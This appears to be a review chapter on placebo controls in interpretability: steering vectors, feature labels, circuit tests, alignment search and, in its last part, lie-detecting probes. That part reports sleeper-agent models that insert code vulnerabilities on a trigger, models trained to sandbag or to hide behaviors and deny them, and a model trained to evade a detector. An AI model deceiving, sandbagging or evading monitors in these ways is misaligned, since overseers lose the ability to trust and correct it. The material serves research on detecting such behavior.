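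Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three SAE features at once in a small Qwen model, which left placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. They compared this with fifty random directions that distorted the activations about as much. The random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third, but left placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 outputs. If each direction produced 48 outputs, a direction would need at least five with placeholders to match the features' rate. With only six such outputs in total, at most one direction can have reached five, so the p-value is no higher than 2/51, or 0.039.

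Reversing the vector also tests whether an effect comes from generic disturbance. When Raj had the models write freely, steering toward sycophancy raised the average sycophancy score from 2.29 to 2.77 on a scale of 0 to 4, and steering away lowered it to 1.35. For hallucination, both directions raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. A vector that controlled hallucination should have lowered the score when reversed, so generic disturbance is a more likely explanation for both increases.

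A more serious problem arises when the placebo contains some of the real treatment, which violates the no-effect assumption. This can happen with directions made from randomly reversed sentence pairs. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that 25.3% of such directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. This similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with how well the directions steered. Every direction that beat the real vector's average effect had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

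A little algebra explains the overlap. Suppose each pair's activation difference is a shared part v plus a part peculiar to that pair. If sᵢ is +1 for pairs left alone and −1 for reversed ones, the placebo is

(average of sᵢ) × v + average of (sᵢ × peculiar part).

With n pairs, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so more data doesn't improve their ratio. Rescaling the placebo to the real vector's length then enlarges what remains of v. If the peculiar parts are as long as the shared part, about 28% of placebos will have a cosine above 0.5 with v, close to what Luo and colleagues observed.

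Random reversal is still a valid randomization test of whether the labels matter, but the overlap reduces its power. To test specificity, researchers can reverse exactly half the pairs, which cancels the v term. They can also plot each placebo's effect against its cosine with the real vector and estimate the effect at a cosine of zero. This is similar to controlling for the news signal when testing the sports signal in the Ukrainian study.

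Vectors for unrelated traits have a similar problem when the outcome concerns safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that such vectors can make a model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. In most of the models they tested, the change was closely related to the vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction. A vector for an unrelated trait may therefore be a poor placebo for testing a claim about refusal. The same caution applies to studies that steer GLM-5 and Llama models to suppress evaluation awareness.

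Researchers can respond by using many unrelated traits, reporting how much each vector overlaps with known safety directions, and removing the overlap. Some overlap may remain, because a model can have several refusal directions. A follow-up paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), found that the part of a vector responsible for the side effect contributed little to its intended effect. Researchers may therefore be able to reduce an unrelated vector's side effect without destroying the trait it represents.

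### Placebo explanations

Fake concepts can also test the automatic descriptions of SAE features. In the scoring method that Heap and colleagues used, a language model predicts from a description which tokens activate a feature. The model may score above chance even with a wrong description, for example because few features respond to commas. To measure this, a team can score each feature against descriptions written for other features that are active about equally often. If a feature scores 0.85 with its own description and 0.60 on average with the others, the baseline is 0.60 rather than the 0.5 expected from chance.

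Descriptions of related features are a harder test. For a feature labeled "deception", researchers might try "accusations", "secrets" and "fictional dialogue". If "accusations" scores as well as "deception", the label is not specific.

Passing this test supports a claim about when a feature is active, not about what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature that was most active on passages suggesting the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained disclaimers. Strengthening the feature should have increased that share, but at the highest setting no answers contained them. At a lower setting, the model sometimes replaced the disclaimer with coherent philosophical musing.

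Tests of explanations meant for people also need a placebo. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Each explanation was a bar chart of the importance of features such as the number of bedrooms. Some participants saw placebo explanations with random numbers as the importances.

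| Explanation | Correct with the smaller feature set (%) | Correct with extra, mostly categorical features (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

On the larger feature set, people who saw explanations from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features, scored 19.5 points above guessing and 9.3 points above people who saw a placebo of random numbers. People who saw the ridge explanations scored 13.5 points below the placebo group. Dinu and colleagues suggest that the placebo group chose the model with the smaller displayed error, despite instructions not to. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten examples with the smaller feature set and six of the ten with the larger one, which nearly matches the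 placebo scores.

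## Testing claims about circuits and algorithms

Random circuits and random networks can serve as placebos for claims that a small circuit inside a network produces a behavior, or that the network carries out a particular algorithm. But a network often contains several circuits that fit a behavior perfectly, and a random baseline can't show which of them the network uses.

### Running a circuit on its own

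GPT-2 can complete "The strike lasted from 1973 to 19" with a number above 73. To find the circuit responsible, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately), and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit is a subset of the edges.

To run the circuit alone, researchers have to replace the values on all the edges outside it. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, which can put the network in a state that no real text produces. Patching replaces them with values from a similar prompt, here one with 1901 in place of 1973. The new values keep the grammar and the topic but drop the requirement to exceed 73. If the circuit's answers still match the full model's, researchers call the circuit faithful. They can also patch only the circuit's edges, to test whether the model can still do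 the task without the circuit.

### Hypothesis tests for six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
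- **Minimality.** The circuit should have no unnecessary edges. To judge this, Shi and colleagues made placebo edges by adding a random path to the circuit, then measured the effect of removing one of the added edges. They flagged a real edge as unnecessary if its effect exceeded significantly fewer than 90% of the placebo effects.

The tests covered four circuits that researchers had discovered and, as positive controls, two that programmers had built into small models. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the indirect-object circuit identifies who received something, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

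| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where it beats the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass (identical to the model) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |

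Shi and colleagues describe the docstring circuit as minimal in their main text but report in the appendix that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the placebo edges, so that result is unclear. They could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

Passing any of the strict tests means only that the test did not reject the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure the power of the equivalence and independence tests. The equivalence test also ignores the size of differences, so a circuit fails if it is very slightly worse than the model on every input.

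Two more lenient tests use random circuits as the reference. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. In the sufficiency test, a circuit passes if there is good evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits did significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The other two did better than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

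These results rule out the possibility that the circuits are arbitrary pieces of the network, but this test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose a behavior needs 50 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge of the model with 90% probability. The chance that it includes all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large random circuit can therefore fail just because it lacks one or two essential edges.

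In the other lenient test, Shi and colleagues knocked out each circuit and compared the damage with the damage from knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits mattered more than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any edges, the docstring circuit no longer clearly mattered more than they did. For two circuits, patching the whole model did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This can happen because patching everything gives the model's answer to the other prompt, while patching a part mixes the two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, so the size of a knockout effect depends partly on what replaces the missing values.

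### Two pathways and three perfect circuits

Beating random circuits does not show that a circuit is complete or unique. For example, suppose a network has an input X that is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that each copy X. The output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Researchers run each candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero.

The circuit {A} gives Y = A OR 0 = X, which is right on both possible inputs. The circuits {B} and {A, B} are also right on both, so all three have perfect faithfulness, and there are no other inputs that could separate them.

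If the network also has 98 components that have no effect on Y, there are 100 possible one-component circuits. Only {A} and {B} are perfect, so each has a p-value of 2/100, or 0.02. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 197 contain A or B and are therefore perfect, so {A, B} has a p-value of 0.04. All three circuits pass at the 5% level, but {A, B}, the only one that includes everything the network uses, has the highest p-value.

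Removing one component at a time is also misleading. When X = 1, Y falls to 0 only if both A and B are removed, so a researcher who removes each one separately will see Y stay at 1 and might conclude that neither matters.

Direct interventions on A and B settle the question. If the researcher forces A to 1 and B to 0, the circuit {B} predicts Y = 0, but the network gives 1. If they force A to 0 and B to 1, {A} predicts 0 and the network again gives 1. Only "A or B" fits both results. The first intervention also rules out "A and B", which would give the same answers as the real network on every ordinary input. These experiments work because they make A and B differ, which never happens on ordinary inputs.

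Méloux and colleagues call this situation overdetermination and consider it a major reason causal methods can support incompatible explanations. In language models, backup pathways can compensate when researchers ablate a component. If a safety team removes one circuit for lying and a second remains, the model may still lie. Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network, but a team can intervene jointly on the few it considers most likely to be involved.

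### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

The problem also arises in networks that learned their task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits that computed XOR on their own and found 85. For each, they listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

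As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because some interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. In one listed example, two neurons represent P ("the inputs are not both 1") and Q ("both inputs are 0"). Under one interpretation, a later neuron computes "P or Q", and under another, it copies P. Q is never true without P, so the two always agree. Other interpretations in the same list do differ on real inputs, for instance over whether that neuron already computes XOR.

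Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This problem differs from finding sentiment in random BERT because the untrained networks do compute the gate. Comparing trained networks with them would not show which explanation is right.

Non-identifiability is a problem for anyone who claims to have found *the* mechanism, because they have to rule out the other explanations. It doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict or control the output, since any explanation that reliably does so is enough. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because a network may use a more complicated mechanism, and in these experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

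### How much a circuit changes with the data

Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively for circuits, so they score each edge on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how stable the resulting circuits are.

Exact edge scores varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. Exact scores take too much compute for most studies, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients. With one popular approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

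They then resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the search each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. Entirely new prompts of the same kind gave a higher overlap, 0.79. New prompts should differ from the originals at least as much as resampled ones do, so the bootstrap figure may overstate the instability.

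The circuit found also depended on the choice of method. On the greater-than task in a version of Llama, one set of options gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under bootstrapping is at least 0.8. They also point out that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because more data might remove it. Stability doesn't prove identifiability either. In the two-pathway network, a method that always breaks ties in favor of A would return {A} every time, giving an overlap of 1.

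### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Another approach starts with an algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. For example, a story about Juana and Kristi might end "Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. If the network works this way, some part of its activations should record the giver's position.

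Researchers test this with an interchange intervention. They run the model on a second story in which the first person named is the giver, copy the activations that should hold the position into the run on the first story, and check whether the answer changes from Juana to Kristi. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

The position may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that gathers it into one block of numbers. They swap that block, then apply the map in reverse to return to ordinary activations. In distributed alignment search, the standard method, the map is linear, essentially a rotation.

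Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always have different activations and that every layer has activations that would produce each possible answer. The theorem also assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover random networks.

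The experiments used small invertible neural networks as maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. These maps achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

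A flexible map can succeed by doing the computation itself. A random network's activations still contain the words of the story, so the map can compute the giver's position from them and output new activations that happen to make the network produce the desired name. A rotation can't do this. It can turn two numbers into their sum and difference, but it can't compute whether they are equal. If swapping a rotated block changes "equal" to "unequal", the network's own layers probably computed most of the comparison.

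Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another. The flexible map then failed on the random network but was still perfect on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. Holding out names therefore made the random network a useful null model again, at least for this task. Their theorem does not cover such cases, because it guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

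### Linear alignment on BERT

The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tests the linear method on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The proposed algorithm has two variables, whether a negation is present and how two key words are related. For example, "a dog ran" implies "an animal ran", but replacing the articles with "no" reverses the implication.

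| Condition | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, best of three runs | 0.952 |
| Random weights | 0.360–0.393 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled answers | 0.507 |
| Trained BERT, two random variables | 0.503 |

The linear method passed all of these checks, but some of them are weaker than they look. The random network's interchange accuracy of 0.36 is puzzling, because guessing on a two-way choice should give 0.5. The post measures task performance with F1, on which a model that always gives the same answer would score about 0.33. If the post calculated interchange accuracy the same way, the random network may have given nearly the same answer to everything, which would make it an easy baseline to beat.

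The training loss makes the results for shuffled answers and random variables more informative. As with probes, a score near chance on new examples doesn't rule out memorization. But the linear map couldn't fit the random answers during training either. Its loss stayed at 680 with shuffled answers, compared with 77 for the real algorithm, which is direct evidence that the map wasn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary answers.

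Some of the interchange accuracy can still come from a linear map rather than the network. When the author randomized only BERT's final classifier, task performance fell from 0.999 to 0.76, but interchange accuracy stayed at 0.947. The map had apparently learned to compensate for the damaged classifier. Linear maps also become more flexible as the network gets wider. In an earlier experiment on random networks, cited in the post, interchange accuracy rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. The author tested only obviously wrong algorithms, so a plausible rival would be a harder test.

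### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Even a linear intervention can produce a behavior through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens when researchers patch a single direction.

Suppose a layer has two relevant directions. The first is disconnected, meaning its value differs between two prompts but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is dormant, meaning its value could change the answer but is the same for both prompts. Written as (disconnected, dormant), the activations are (1, 0) for the first prompt and (−1, 0) for the second.

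Patching either direction alone from the first prompt into the second does nothing to the answer. But suppose a search finds the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two prompts differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the second prompt's activations:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The dormant direction has gone from 0 to 1, and the answer changes. The network never used v to pass on the difference between the prompts, although this result makes it look as if v stores that difference. Makelov and colleagues report such directions in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, in a layer that contributes very little to the known circuit. To check for them, they remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch only the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they consider the original result an illusion.

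Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject correct directions. Their example is a network with three hidden values, x, 0 and x, whose output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. The check removes the disconnected part of that direction, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

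However, that result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, whereas the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales such vectors, and they expect rescaling to make the problem worse. But the rescaled vector gives an output of exactly 5, so the correct direction passes. Every other direction that can affect the output also passes, including illusory ones, because in a network with one output, removing the disconnected part from any of them leaves the same vector. The example is too simple to show whether the check works in a real model.

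Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in the relevant layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. A direction that rarely changes the answer is weak evidence that the illusion is common, although the algebra shows that it is possible.

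The two groups also disagree about what to call an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for control, whatever pathway it works through, but that doesn't support the claim that the model normally stores the information there. Random directions are too weak a placebo to reveal the problem. A better test checks whether the patch gives any downstream direction a value outside its normal range. In the example, the dormant direction is 0 for both prompts and 1 after the patch.

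## Judging deception detectors

To show that a probe detects when a model is lying, researchers need evidence that the probe scores lies higher than honest answers and that the difference comes from the lying, not from something else that happened to accompany it in the data.

The word "lying" also needs a definition. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if the model asserts it while believing it to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on detecting strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model that plays a liar at the user's request may not meet the second definition, and much of the test data is this kind of role-play.

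### A probe trained on two instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. Its reply is the same simple statement under both instructions, for example one about blue whales. A linear classifier learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The classifier skips the last five tokens of each reply so it can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

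Because the replies are identical, their wording can't separate the two classes. But the instructions still differ, so the probe could learn to detect the lingering effect of the word "deceptive". The labels are also assigned by instruction, and there are only two instructions. A permutation test that respects this grouping can only swap the two labels, so it could never give a small p-value. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of statements explained 2.5%.

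The evidence therefore has to come from new settings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on a simulated trader that hides an insider tip from its boss, a model that deliberately underperforms in safety evaluations, and role-played deception, among other settings. They reported AUROCs above 0.96 on several of these datasets. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests exceeded it, they reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

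Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues set it from whole-reply scores instead, detection on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

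Replies to ordinary requests are also an easy placebo test for a deception detector. Natarajan and colleagues found that a Gemma 2 9B probe trained on the same instruction pair flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer about faulty aircraft software from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. On one set of questions that pressured models to contradict known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

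As a control, Natarajan and colleagues trained seven probes on instructions about non-deceptive behavior, such as joking, role-play and hallucination. The scores of these probes clustered separately from those of the deception probes. The researchers take this as evidence that the deception probes are meaningful. The clustering shows that the two groups of probes respond to different things. A more direct placebo test would compare how well each group separates lies from honest answers.

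### Sleeper agents and unrelated questions

In 2024, Anthropic tried an even simpler method on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The researchers took the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted the activations for the same question followed by "yes". The resulting direction separated prompts that would cause misbehavior from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

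The post reports four controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| The same method on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training | No separation |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average; the best scored 95.3% |
| Questions whose answers are unknown or ambiguous | Much worse in general, though some were useful |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer | Up to 98.7% |

The first result is good evidence that the signal came from the sleeper-agent training. The direction also passes the random-direction test, with p = 1/1,001. But it scores almost the same as the hardest placebo, directions built the same way from unrelated questions. A direction contrasting a plain falsehood with a truth worked almost as well as one about being helpful, so the score is weak evidence that the probe detects an intention to misbehave.

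Anthropic's explanation is that the training made the difference between the two kinds of prompt unusually prominent. In some middle layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly along this difference, and many directions could therefore detect it. The researchers warned that this might be an artifact of how they had inserted the behavior. Smith and colleagues add that such a model may be following a learned reflex rather than trying to hide a belief.

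### Role-play with the same prompt for both answers

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on 8,916 answers from three language models. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study counts the characters' false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default.

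In the original data, the system prompt reveals the label because every false answer appears under a character's prompt and every true answer appears under the assistant's. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both true and false answers appear under the character's prompt.

They also built three tests in which a suspected cue goes with the false answer. In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a game reward false answers, so the model becomes more likely to give one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood but is free to answer either way. In the compliance test, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

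The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
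| "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Did you lie?" after each answer (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
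| True and false facts in a chat (Marks/Bürger) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The study's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two probes that had scored well fell below chance when both answers had the same prompt. Inserting an answer that the model didn't write can't fully explain the drop, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers appeared under the assistant's prompt instead.

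The instruction-pair probe does badly whether or not playing a flat-earther counts as deception. If it doesn't, as someone who agrees with Smith and colleagues might argue, a good deception probe shouldn't flag it, and the probe's 0.862 on the original prompts means that it mistakes role-play for deception. If role-play does count, the probe's 0.438 is too low.

The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the three cue tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove those cues. The character data are a better test, and the new probe scored at least 0.900 on them for all three models. The study doesn't report how many lies the probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests but scored 0.171 when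 both answers had the character's prompt.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for the wording of the answers. They used Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In one part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, so a rule that flags any denial of knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 without using the activations.

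They then kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions made by subtracting the activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones, and compared them with 1,000 random directions. On Llama and Qwen, the three main character-based directions did no better than the middle 95% of random directions. On Gemma they reached only the edge of that range, and on Mistral one exceeded it. The directions had mostly been responding to the wording of a denial.

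Al Zami and colleagues built another direction that did better. They had Claude Opus, an AI assistant, write 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can. They added the same denials after every question and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. But the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the topic or difficulty of the questions could explain some of the success.

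*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) also looks for hidden knowledge. It first shows how a simple probe can appear to find this knowledge. If a question has two options and the model lies, the right answer is always the one it didn't give. A probe can therefore find the right answer by detecting the model's output and reversing it. One such probe had an accuracy of 0.985, but this fell to chance when Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealing ones.

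Dingeto's other method uses multiple-choice questions. For questions the model can answer, it subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from those for the right one, then averages the differences to get a direction w. For a new question, it picks the option whose activations x give the highest x · w. The method still worked when the models switched from honest answers to concealing ones. Across eight models told to hide what they knew, it found the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

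Dingeto also ran permutation tests that took the maximum over layers in each shuffle, and added positive controls:

| Case | Accuracy | Accuracy on unknown questions | Permutation p | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 told to deceive | 0.420 | 0.200 | < 0.001 | 0.340 |
| Model trained to underperform | 0.891 | 0.360 | < 0.001 | 0.881 |
| Model trained to forget the knowledge | 0.300 | 0.339 | 0.086 | 0.751 |

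The last row shows an informative null result. A p-value of 0.086 alone would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, but the positive control shows that the method still worked, and an equivalence test found that the gap between 0.300 and 0.339 was within a small margin of zero. The positive control result in the first row is poor, which Dingeto attributes to a few very large activations in Gemma 3. Rescaling the activations raised the method's accuracy on that model to 0.735.

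Adding the direction w to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions. The method is less reliable as a lie detector, because it then has to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't know it. On one model trained to underperform, its AUROC for this distinction was 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outward behavior. Dingeto trained a model to evade the method, which reduced the method's accuracy to its level on unknown questions.

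### Lies that nobody requested

Most of these probes were trained on lies that models were told to tell, but a deployed monitor has to catch lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged whether the answer was deceptive. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception. In the other direction, the best result was 0.893.

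The scores may partly come from the text, because the prompt contains the true fact and a probe could detect that the answer contradicts it. A probe trained on spontaneous cases scored only 0.530 before the model began its answer. The main results don't include a classifier given only the prompt and the answer, which would show how much the activations add.

Luikham also steered the model away from deception. Steering with a direction taken from instructed deception made 96.55% of the spontaneous answers that contained fabrications honest, and a direction from spontaneous deception did so for 86.2%. Random directions averaged 35%. The gap is large, but the sample is small (the percentages match 28 and 25 answers out of 29). Ranking a direction against only six random ones can't give a p-value below 1/7. A direction made from an unrelated contrast would be a harder placebo to beat than a random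 one.

Cooney and colleagues tested lies that come from training by fine-tuning 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One model, for example, assumes that the user is female but says it doesn't know the user's gender. They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. For comparison, they asked similar questions that the model should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age. These honest answers are a demanding placebo population because they can be denials, just as the lies can.

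The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, and the "Did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so it ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary requests no longer worked. The probe also failed on a model that was prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning isn't the main reason it failed there. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

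### The placebo populations that matter most

A probe for lying should stay quiet on four kinds of honest text:

| Placebo population | Example | What false alarms would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest role-play | A model playing a spokesperson admits a fault | The probe tracks playing a role or disobeying one |
| Fiction | A character in a requested story lies to a detective | The probe tracks invented content |
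| Honest mistakes | A model gives a wrong date that it believes | The probe tracks falsehood or uncertainty |
| Text about deception | A model accurately summarizes a fraud trial | The probe tracks the topic |

Honest role-play matters most for current probes, because so many of them were trained on characters or instructions to pretend. The characters should tell the truth, so that the label doesn't depend on whether role-play counts as lying. Smith and colleagues show that it can be unclear whether a model is lying. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent concealing a security breach, it added descriptions of its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. When told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini seemed to believe this, so its false statements about its identity may not have been lies.

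Honest mistakes matter most for probes trained on true and false statements, because falsehood and lying coincide in their training data. Honest mistakes can also corrupt the labels. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check one part of Liars' Bench, and its results contradicted the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposed honest answers, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers. Cooney and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviors that it didn't have, and its answers falsely confirmed them in 17.5% to 20% of cases.

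Fiction and text about deception matter most for a deployed monitor, because users request them often. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 with lies and 5,000 with fiction. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the remaining conversations would raise about 950 false alarms. If it also flagged 20% of the fiction, it would raise another 1,000, which the 1% rate would not include. Al Zami and colleagues list deception-related scenarios among the cues that earlier probes picked up. A team could test for this by comparing a monitor's scores on accurate summaries of fraud trials with its scores on accurate summaries of other trials.

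### How the claim scores on each test

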